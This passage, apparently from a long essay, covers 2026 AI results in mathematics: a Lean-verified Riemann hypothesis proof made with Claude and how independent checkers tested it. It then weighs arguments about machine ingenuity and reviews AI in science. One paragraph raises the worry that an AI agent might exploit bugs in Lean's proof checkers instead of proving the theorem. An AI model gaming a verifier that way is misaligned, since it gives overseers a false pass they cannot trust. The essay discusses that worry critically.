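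Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,200 has at most 1,200 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there are at most 120 solutions. To show that a zero is tenfold, he used derivatives, which measure how fast something changes. This works for a polynomial because it has a variable. The method doesn't carry over to whole numbers such as 12, because they have no variable to take a derivative with respect to.

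Alpöge says he used a chain of theta lifts as a substitute for the derivative. Theta lifts are operations that turn a highly symmetrical function into another function with a different kind of symmetry. He credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude proposed making the length equal to the square root of a quantity *X* in the argument. It also reports that the last entry in Alpöge's timeline, for 16 November, is "GRH", short for the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a wider family of functions.

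By this account a human had the strategic idea and Claude did much of what made it work. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." He also admitted that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, that he had described them from a machine-written summary, and that his description "might make zero sense," as Hindustan Times reports. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in remarks reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

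The account comes from Alpöge alone, and he works for the company that sells Claude. According to Mint (2026), he asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce the result, because Anthropic was about to go public. Alpöge called the timing horrible and said that a cynical reading would be false. His description isn't obviously flattering, which is some reason to believe it. But it can't show how far Claude would have got with a less able partner. Alpöge is a professional number theorist who had chosen a promising direction, and a person who just typed in "prove the Riemann hypothesis" might have got nowhere. According to IBTimes Australia, he didn't say which version of Claude he used, so outsiders can't easily test this.

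### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no proof that people could read. Newspapers widely reported that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, a figure he later said was a joke. He had made the text as long as possible because he found large numbers funny. He conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles," according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

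Mathematicians had good reason to be suspicious, because people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody could read 17 million lines, so mathematicians relied on checks that answered Buzzard's four questions about proofs in Lean.

The formal statement of the hypothesis was older than the proof, so Alpöge could not have phrased it to suit his proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described how they added the zeta function and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The statement is that if *s* is a zero of the zeta function, and *s* is not 1 or one of the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The formal version is about two lines long, so experts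 in Lean and number theory could check it by eye.

To make sure Alpöge had proved this statement and not a similar-looking one, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent tools then compared this version with his theorem and found that they were the same.

A formal proof can also assume what it is meant to prove. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, including any step the programmer left blank. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depended only on the three standard axioms used in ordinary Lean proofs. He also compared the proof's copy of Mathlib with the official one, byte for byte, in case someone had altered a definition.

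Lean itself could still have accepted a false step. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that this worry had grown during the year. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in other programs that check Lean proofs. Some began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. When Alpöge made his announcement, Breitner had just finished con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

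Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in the exported proof in three minutes and 15 seconds. Nanoda, a checker written by other programmers in a different language, accepted it in about 28 minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted every file, although Sutherland had to raise its time limit for five of them. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported proof when Sutherland published these results, and the communities reported the next day that the kernel had accepted it too. These checks used a plain data file so that any malicious code hidden in Alpöge's files could not interfere.

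Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic. He published the files and commands for repeating the checks, so anyone with a large enough computer can do so without Claude. The apparent conflict of interest therefore makes little difference. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

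James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put the chance that the proof was correct at 98 or 99 percent while the checks were still running. The chance should be higher now that several independent checkers have accepted the proof. This proof is probably less likely to contain an error than a long proof that a few referees have read.

The checks cover less than some headlines did. Sutherland notes that the generalised version in the files applies to a family called Dirichlet L-functions. Similar conjectures about much wider families are still open.

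### Where the proof stands, and a rival

The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require a solver to publish the proof in a suitable outlet, wait at least two years and win general acceptance from mathematicians. Alpöge has published no conventional paper, so the two-year wait has not begun. The listing follows from these rules and gives no reason to doubt the result.

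Mathematicians are now trying to understand the proof. Rubinstein has circulated a draft explanation, and Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously. One way to measure their progress is the de Bruijn factor, which Computational Complexity (2026) defines as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human version. Nobody can calculate it for this proof until somebody writes the human version. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he didn't fully understand. The next section discusses whether such a proof shows ingenuity or teaches people anything.

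Conrad was also the thesis adviser of Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who may have proved the hypothesis without AI. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years and had shown his work to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. On 20 November, hours after the announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford made Masullo's unfinished draft public. The draft is more than 900 pages long and takes a completely different approach. Masullo had avoided AI partly because he feared that his ideas might appear in a model's output without credit.

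Conrad considers the draft credible and sees no major gaps, but he is not a neutral judge of his former student's work. Masullo says it has many imperfections and is not ready to submit. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as far from ready. Nobody has checked it in Lean. If the draft is correct, one determined person could prove the hypothesis, and AI did so first by a few months or years. If it is wrong, Alpöge and Claude have the only proof.

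### Failures and selection bias

All these results became famous because they succeeded. A September 2026 test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, is more informative about ordinary performance. Epoch AI gave models a fixed budget to work on 68 open Erdős problems, and the best model solved 2.

That is about 3%, but with so few successes, the true rate for problems of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. Google DeepMind's run earlier in the year produced 5 apparently new solutions from 700 problems, which is less than 1%, though the two tests used different problems and amounts of computing.

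A company can announce many solutions even if its model has a low success rate. If it tries 5,000 open problems and solves 3% of them, it can publish 150 correct solutions and not mention the other 4,850 problems. Because of this selection bias, a reader who sees only the papers might conclude that the model solves nearly everything it tries. To correct for this, readers need to know how many problems the company tried, which companies rarely disclose.

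Companies can also select problems in a less obvious way, by having a system try thousands of open ones. Some will be much easier than anyone realised, perhaps because the right technique belongs to another field or because no good mathematician ever spent a month on them. The system will solve those first, so its list of successes will overstate its ability to solve a problem that somebody else picks.

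Selection bias doesn't make any single proof less correct, even if the attempt that produced it was unlikely to succeed.

Yudkowsky has argued that the Riemann hypothesis escapes this criticism because it was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, so nobody chose it after seeing that AI could solve it. Until November, he wrote, people could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easier for it. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035.

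This is a good argument, and it makes the proof much stronger evidence than solutions to another hundred Erdős problems would be, but it doesn't remove the bias entirely. A solution to any of the Clay Institute's problems would have caused a sensation, so AI had several chances to cause one. Anthropic's attempt in August had also failed, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many other attempts on the hypothesis failed. Still, the 167 years of failed human attempts to prove it should count too.

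The difference in effort also matters. Epoch's models had a fixed budget and no expert to guide them, whereas OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge guided Claude for six weeks. Epoch's 3% is a fair guide to how models do on open problems without help, but the best results of 2026 better show what AI can do with a lot of computing power or a very good mathematician.

### Which senses of "solve" these cases meet

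AI can solve problems humans have not solved, in the sense of finding answers that nobody had published. The Riemann hypothesis, the unit-distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture were open problems until people working with AI, or AI with little help, found the answers. The ten Erdős problems of October 2025 don't count because their answers had already been published.

It is less clear how often the method was also new. OpenAI's agents relied on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach to fluids. In the Riemann proof, the replacement for Stepanov's derivative appears to be new, but Alpöge says it was his own idea. People have yet to work out what Claude added in the parts Alpöge doesn't understand.

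Some of the work would have taken any person too long, such as writing 17 million lines of Lean by hand or spending a century of continuous effort on one problem about fluids. The answers themselves may still have been within human reach. A shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis may well exist, and Masullo may have written one.

People chose nearly all the problems. Erdős and Riemann posed theirs long before computers could attempt them. The August result on the zeros of the zeta function comes closest to an exception, because nobody had asked for it and Claude offered to write it up as a paper.

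## Arguments that machines lack ingenuity

Many people accept that the proofs of 2026 are correct but deny that a machine showed any ingenuity in finding them. They expect machines to fail at different things, so a proof can refute one of their arguments without refuting another.

### Gödel and the mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two theorems that some people take as a permanent limit on machines. Both are about formal systems, which are fixed lists of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that any consistent system with enough arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. The second is that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

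To prove the first theorem, Gödel constructed a statement, usually called G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement." If the system proved G, it would contradict itself, so a consistent system can't prove G. Since that is what G states, G is true.

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this that the mind is not a machine. A machine has a definite number of basic operations, so with enough time and paper someone could write down its rules as a formal system. The mathematical truths it can produce are the theorems of that system. The machine can't produce the system's G, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so the machine doesn't match the person's mind. Adding G to the axioms doesn't help, because that makes a new machine with a new G.

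The physicist Roger Penrose later based an argument on a mathematician's own reasoning. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets it out in four steps. Suppose a formal system F captures everything the mathematician can work out. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She can therefore see that G, the Gödel sentence of F′, is true. But F′ can't prove G, even though F′ was supposed to capture her reasoning. Penrose concluded that no such F exists.

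The standard reply is that Gödel showed only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a program can prove that much too. The mathematician is ahead of the machine only if she also knows the system is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish that for a system complicated enough to match a human mind. People have also been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Mathematicians relied on an informal theory of sets until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1901.

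The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes Lucas's answer to the objection that people are inconsistent. He said that people do contradict themselves, but by mistake, and that they change their minds when they notice. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, and people don't believe just anything. This describes people well, but someone who corrects the contradictions she notices may still hold others. The description also fits a program that drops a claim when a checker rejects it.

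C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude from this that everyone else has a mental power Lucas lacks.

A program also need not behave like one fixed, consistent system. A language model makes false statements, takes some of them back, and changes when its developers train it further. The computer running it follows definite rules, but the model's statements taken together are inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent systems. Lucas considered a machine that adopts unproved statements and drops any that lead to a contradiction. He argued that its rules for doing so would form another system with its own G. But to know that this G is true, someone would again have to know that the system is consistent.

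Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument think it fails. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) presents theorems that count against both versions. As the philosopher Peter Koellner explains, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical questions the mind can never answer. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) goes further than the standard reply and claims that ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency if consistency is defined differently from how Gödel expressed it. The standard reply doesn't depend on that claim.

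The proof of the Riemann hypothesis still doesn't refute Lucas. It uses only Lean's standard axioms, so the hypothesis is a theorem of a fixed formal system, and Lucas never denied that machines could prove such theorems. He expected them to outdo people in nearly every respect and admitted that the one question they couldn't answer was "niggling." Even if he was right, a machine could prove every theorem that interests mathematicians and cure every disease. Gödel's theorems may limit what AI can do, as The Indian Express' *Gödel and the logical limits of AI* suggested in November 2026, but people who work from the same axioms face the same limit.

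### Whether machines only recombine known ideas

A more practical objection is that machines only combine ideas people have already had. A model trained on nearly all published mathematics can try combinations that no single person knows enough to try, and some will work. On this view, such a model should do well for a while, then fail on problems that need an idea nobody has had.

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg took a similar view of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He told Mashable it was "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do," as quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. There are many polynomials, and checking them all is hard for people but not for machines. He still considered the counterexample a significant achievement for AI, though he thought mathematicians learned almost nothing from it.

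If Claude had simply checked polynomials until one worked, it would have been like the clerk searching through fingerprint cards. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports that Tao thought this very unlikely. A rule that turns three numbers into three others using polynomials of degree up to seven has 360 coefficients to choose, 120 for each polynomial. Its Jacobian determinant is a polynomial of degree up to 18, which has 1,330 coefficients, and all of them except the constant have to be zero. That makes 1,329 equations in 360 unknowns, and a system with so many more equations than unknowns usually has no useful solution. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² rules to check.

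So something must have narrowed the search enormously. Tao later rebuilt the counterexample by multiplying simple polynomials, although one of the coincidences that make it work still had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation. His reconstruction shows that there was an idea behind the counterexample, but not that Claude found it in that form.

There is also better evidence that AI systems do more than copy. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved without ever putting the solutions online. Experts graded four AI systems' attempts at ten of these problems. For seven, at least one system produced a solution that needed at most minor revisions. The systems couldn't have read the mathematicians' solutions, though they may well have read about every technique involved.

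The best evidence that AI recombines existing ideas is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, because the general approach came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. People also chose when to attempt the problem. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, said that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of these problems to be solved. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI also knew how he and Alpöge were approaching it. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

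The two results on the zeta function may differ in this respect. Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many things "that people had toyed with" but had not managed to put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients." The step that Alpöge credits to Claude, the length of the chain of theta lifts, is a real contribution but not a new branch of mathematics.

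Human discovery also involves much recombining and guessing. In the 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked like a language model at a high temperature. Kepler first tried to fit the five regular solids, such as the cube, between the orbits of the six known planets. The data differed from this scheme by about 10%, and he spent years on other ideas before he found that the orbits are ellipses. He published his third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, in a book about the musical harmonies of the planets. Tao agreed that Kepler had to try many ideas, but pointed out that Kepler could reject the bad ones only because Tycho Brahe had measured the planets' positions ten times more precisely than anyone before.

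Kepler spent much of his career joining known ideas, so doing the same does not show that a machine lacks ingenuity. The objection that machines only recombine ideas also risks becoming impossible to test, since even a novel only combines words from the dictionary. For the objection to predict anything, critics have to say in advance what would count as more than recombination.

Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity: combining, exploring and transforming. The Jacobian counterexample, like AlphaEvolve's constructions, probably came from exploring, since it obeys the ordinary rules of algebra. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as Keating describes it, is an example of combining. No machine has yet clearly transformed a field, as mathematicians did when they accepted negative numbers and could subtract three from two. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher with a strong commercial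 interest in claiming otherwise, said in August that the company's Astra model wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures, according to the blogger Alberto.

Mathematicians call this kind of work theory building, and many had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require it. Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. One useful test will be whether other mathematicians want to use a definition from Claude's part of the proof for something else.

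### Deutsch on explanations

Kepler's laws described how the planets move but didn't explain why. Several decades later, Isaac Newton explained all three laws with one theory of gravity. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks current AI lacks this kind of achievement.

In "The Beginning of Infinity" (2011), Deutsch argued that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise them. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details spoils it. The Greeks said that winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. Someone could replace the grief with anger, or the daughter with a son, and the story would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted. This is hard to vary because the tilt also determines how high the Sun rises and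 makes winter in Australia fall in July.

In "Creative Blocks" (2012), Deutsch argued that the laws of physics imply that a computer could in principle do everything a brain does. He sides with Turing against Lucas on this. But he thought that programmers didn't yet understand how people create explanations, and that programs which got better at set tasks would bring them no closer to understanding this.

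FunSearch and AlphaEvolve do only part of what he describes. They guess and then discard the guesses that fail, but people chose the problem and wrote the checker, and neither system could conclude that the checker was testing for the wrong thing. A scientist can question how a problem is framed. Kepler, for example, had to give up the assumption that orbits are made of circles, which astronomers had held for about two thousand years.

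None of the mathematical results of 2026 counts strongly against Deutsch's view. A proof can be correct without being a good explanation, and Alpöge's Lean code, which admittedly contains garbage, must be among the easiest proofs to vary. At an event in Berlin in 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch about a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that such a model would change his mind, so his view can be tested, but no machine has yet met that test.

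### Chollet on learning from little experience

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, objected that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy it with enough training. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several terms, his measure is the average over many tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

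Here generalisation difficulty is how far a task differs from what the system has practised, priors are what it knew at the start, and experience is how much it has practised. If one learner passes a driving test after 20 hours of lessons and another needs 2,000, they can drive equally well, but the first is much better at learning to drive.

Chollet also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to need little knowledge beyond basics such as counting and recognising objects, so memorising facts shouldn't help. For years, the scores seemed to support him. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in "OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub" (2024)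 that language models' scores had risen from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in early 2024.

By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%, according to the foundation's "Claude Opus 5" (2026). The foundation had meanwhile released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. The best AI score was 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

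In September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (2026). The scores differ because each used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the games and manages what it remembers. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. The 62.7% is the right figure to compare with the earlier scores, and even that is a remarkable rise from 0.50% in under six months. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had the full range of human abilities.

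These scores refute the prediction that language models would keep failing at unfamiliar puzzles. They don't refute Chollet's definition, because they don't account for most of its denominator, which includes experience. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. A model trained on ten trillion words has had more than 45,000 times as many. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games, which would add to that experience. So a person probably still learns far more from each example than a model does.

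A model's need for many training examples matters a great deal if a task has few of them. It matters less to someone who wants an answer, because a model trains once and can then work on any number of problems.

### Two complaints about understanding

NPR quoted several mathematicians who had tried to read OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Maynard said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a Brown University mathematician who had worked with Tao on AlphaEvolve's problems, complained that it didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. According to The Indian Express, a preprint has since argued that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't follow the paper's argument. If so, even a patient reader of the paper wouldn't learn how the verified proof works.

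The Riemann proof is even harder to learn from. Buzzard said mathematicians know the proof is correct but don't know what it is. Claude's written version is 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge hasn't released it.

These complaints are about whether people understand the machine's answer, but people often treat them as evidence that the machine doesn't understand mathematics. A doctor with terrible handwriting may understand an illness well, and a student can copy out a clear explanation without understanding it.

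Someone could test whether a model understands a proof by asking it which steps would fail if one assumption were dropped, or by having it use the main idea on a different problem. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample and confirm his calculations while working out why it was true, so a model can be some help with such questions. But he also finds that AI systems often write at length about trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. A writer who understood the argument would be less likely to do that, though a model may also do it because nobody trained it to explain things well. Some philosophers would deny that a machine understands anything even if it passed every such test, but their objection is about what minds are, and the machine could still solve problems if they were right.

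The complaint that people don't understand the answer is serious in its own right. De Toffoli and Duede point out that a traditional proof lets a mathematician check a claim without trusting anyone else. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because of the Lean checks is relying on software and on the people who ran it. The checks are a good reason to believe the hypothesis, but they give a mathematician nothing to use on the next problem.

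### What mathematicians want from a proof

In an essay that began as a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, Tao asks readers to assume that AI will soon be able to do much of mathematical research. He wants to discuss what mathematicians value instead of what machines can do. Mathematicians have many goals, such as solving problems, building theories and training students. In the past, progress on one usually helped with the others, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to measure overall progress. If companies use AI to raise that count as much as they can, it will no longer indicate much about progress on the other goals.

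Tao describes five stages that a mathematical result goes through. Someone finds a proof, someone checks it, someone explains it, other mathematicians absorb it, and eventually it becomes part of the textbooks. AI has sped up the first two stages enormously, which may only leave more results waiting to be explained and absorbed. Tao would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. He also warns that a proof can be too polished, because readers learn where the difficulty lies when a human author apologises for an awkward step or takes unusual care over a lemma.

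He was blunter in "Math 2.0," a lecture at Caltech on 9 October. He said that open problems are like lighthouses that help people explore, and that the insights from failed attempts can be worth more than the solution. According to The Indian Express, he called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving "actively harmful" to mathematics. After the Riemann proof, he compared the method to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren, as quoted in *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express.

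Others share his worry. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Maynard and Hairer signed it. OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians, including Hairer, but said the group would have no say in how fast the company pursued new results. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt.

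The strip-mining comparison doesn't fit every case. Within a week of the Jacobian counterexample, mathematicians had written tens of papers that built on it, many with help from AI. The counterexample was a short formula that anyone could study, so this case may be better evidence of the value of short answers than of anything about AI. But the Riemann proof may also become readable, and people had 167 years to learn from trying to prove the hypothesis. Tao's argument is stronger for new problems, which AI might solve before anyone has learned much from them.

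Some mathematicians welcome the change. After OpenAI disproved the unit-distance conjecture, Thomas Bloom, who runs the list of Erdős problems, wrote that AI was helping people explore "the cathedral of mathematics" more fully. Keating said he was in awe of the Riemann proof and wanted to understand it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge, had long before imagined a mathematician working by talking through ideas with a computer. In "Rough Structure and Classification" (2000), he expected computers eventually to prove theorems so well that the remaining human skill would be knowing how to use them. He has since led a project to write programs that find proofs the way people do.

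### Choosing what to work on

Several people now say that the scarce human skill is judging which questions matter. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* makes this case, and points out that an AI could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem that add almost nothing to human knowledge.

There is little evidence on how well machines would choose problems, because people have rarely let them. Even Claude's unrequested result on the zeros in August came while it was working on a problem that a person had chosen. A fairer test would be to let a model choose its own questions for a year and then count how many of its answers mathematicians use.

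Even a machine with poor judgement about which problems matter could produce many answers that people want, because people have already identified many important problems, such as curing cancer.

### Which arguments survive

The results of 2026 have refuted the claims that machines can only repeat published answers and that language models can't handle unfamiliar puzzles. They also refuted some expert forecasts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived in November. In October, according to The New Indian Express, Tao thought a proof shouldn't be expected before 2050 and would take a new kind of AI as well as new mathematics.

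None of this affects the Lucas-Penrose argument, which was already weak, or Deutsch's argument, which is stronger because nobody has shown a machine producing a deep new explanation of how the world works. Chollet is probably still right that people learn more from each example. All that remains of the recombination argument is the claim that machines can't build new theories, and mathematicians may be able to judge that claim once they have understood the Riemann proof.

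Complaints that machines lack understanding have mostly become claims about the value of human understanding. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, writes that the main goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. If he is right, a machine could solve every open problem and still leave mathematicians with most of their work to do. But a correct answer that nobody understands can still help an engineer who needs to know whether a bridge will stand, or someone who wants to destroy it.

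## Science and prediction, where answers must be tested against the world

A computer can often check a long formal proof in minutes or hours, but finding out whether a drug works requires giving it to patients and waiting. Outside mathematics, answers usually have to be checked by experiment, which takes longer, costs more and sometimes gives the wrong result.

### When the check is an experiment

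Using AI to design a drug faster does not reduce the number of patients needed to test it. Suppose half the patients with an illness recover without treatment, and a new drug would raise that to 55%. A trial would need about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. If the drug raised recovery only to 52.5%, the trial would need about four times as many.

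Experiments can also produce false positives. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 compounds, of which 10 work. Its test detects 80% of the compounds that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. About 8 working compounds pass, along with about 50 useless ones. The laboratory can repeat the test on those 58, but that takes more time.

A better theory can make worse predictions at first. The second-century astronomer Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the planets' orbits. In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus put the Sun there, but he still assumed that orbits are made of circles. Patel, introducing his interview with Terence Tao, says Copernicus's model was less accurate than Ptolemy's. The historian Owen Gingerich thought the two were about equally inaccurate, but even then astronomers had no reason in the data to switch. A program like FunSearch, which keeps whatever scores best, might well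 have discarded the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

Kepler's ellipses eventually made the new theory more accurate, but he had trouble getting Brahe's data. Tao tells Patel that Brahe had recorded the planets' positions on every clear night for decades and let Kepler see only a little at a time. Kepler copied the records without permission and had to fight Brahe's descendants over them. He needed another ten years to find his third law.

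The most direct test took much longer. If the Earth moves round the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Friedrich Bessel published the first convincing measurement of this shift in 1838, 295 years after Copernicus's book. Patel thinks the theory survived its early years because of a kind of judgement that people can't yet describe, let alone turn into a score for reinforcement learning. If he is right, the methods that worked on open problems in mathematics may do badly with a theory of this kind. But many scientific questions can be checked more quickly.

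### AlphaFold and its human data

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, and measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

Researchers had a good test for such predictions in a contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have given competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. The organisers also arrange the scoring. At CASP14, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 for how closely its predictions matched the measured shapes, and a median of 87 on the hardest proteins. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, considers a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental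 result.

In "Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold" (2021), Jumper and colleagues explained that the program also compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two places in the chain tend to change together, they are probably close in the folded shape, because a change in one often has to make up for a change in the other. AlphaFold learned to use such clues from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, which laboratories had been adding to since 1971.

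AlphaFold does something no person can do, but it needed five decades of human measurements to learn it. Google DeepMind and its partners have since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and a newer version also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drugs. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with laboratory measurements and found that many matched closely, but some were wrong even where AlphaFold was very confident. They recommended treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

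### Chemists' objections to GNoME

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no combination of other compounds of the same elements has lower energy, so it shouldn't break down into them. GNoME's neural network estimated the energy of possible crystals, a slower physics calculation checked the promising ones, and the network trained on the results.

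Merchant and colleagues reported in "Scaling deep learning for materials discovery" (2023) that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the crystals, which is good evidence that GNoME can identify real ones. But the physics calculation doesn't determine whether anyone can make a particular crystal or would have a use for it. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to be useful.

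The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds, using data from Google DeepMind to help choose them. Its team reported making 41 of 58 in 17 days. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray measurements and concluded that the lab had made no new compounds. In many cases, its software had probably mistaken a known compound, in which different atoms share the same positions at random, for a new one in which each kind of atom has its own positions. Running real experiments was not a sufficient test, because the software that interpreted the results was unreliable.

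### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a group of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question his team had worked on for about a decade. He asked how certain pieces of DNA, which spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells, had reached very different species. His team had found, but not yet published, that the shells pick up tails from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter. Within two days the system proposed several explanations and ranked the team's explanation first.

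The answer was less original than it sounds. In 2023 the team had published a paper on how these pieces of DNA take virus tails, and the system had access to it. Penadés told New Scientist that everything was already in print, but in separate places. The co-scientist connected those findings, as Don Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, in response to a well-framed question from Penadés.

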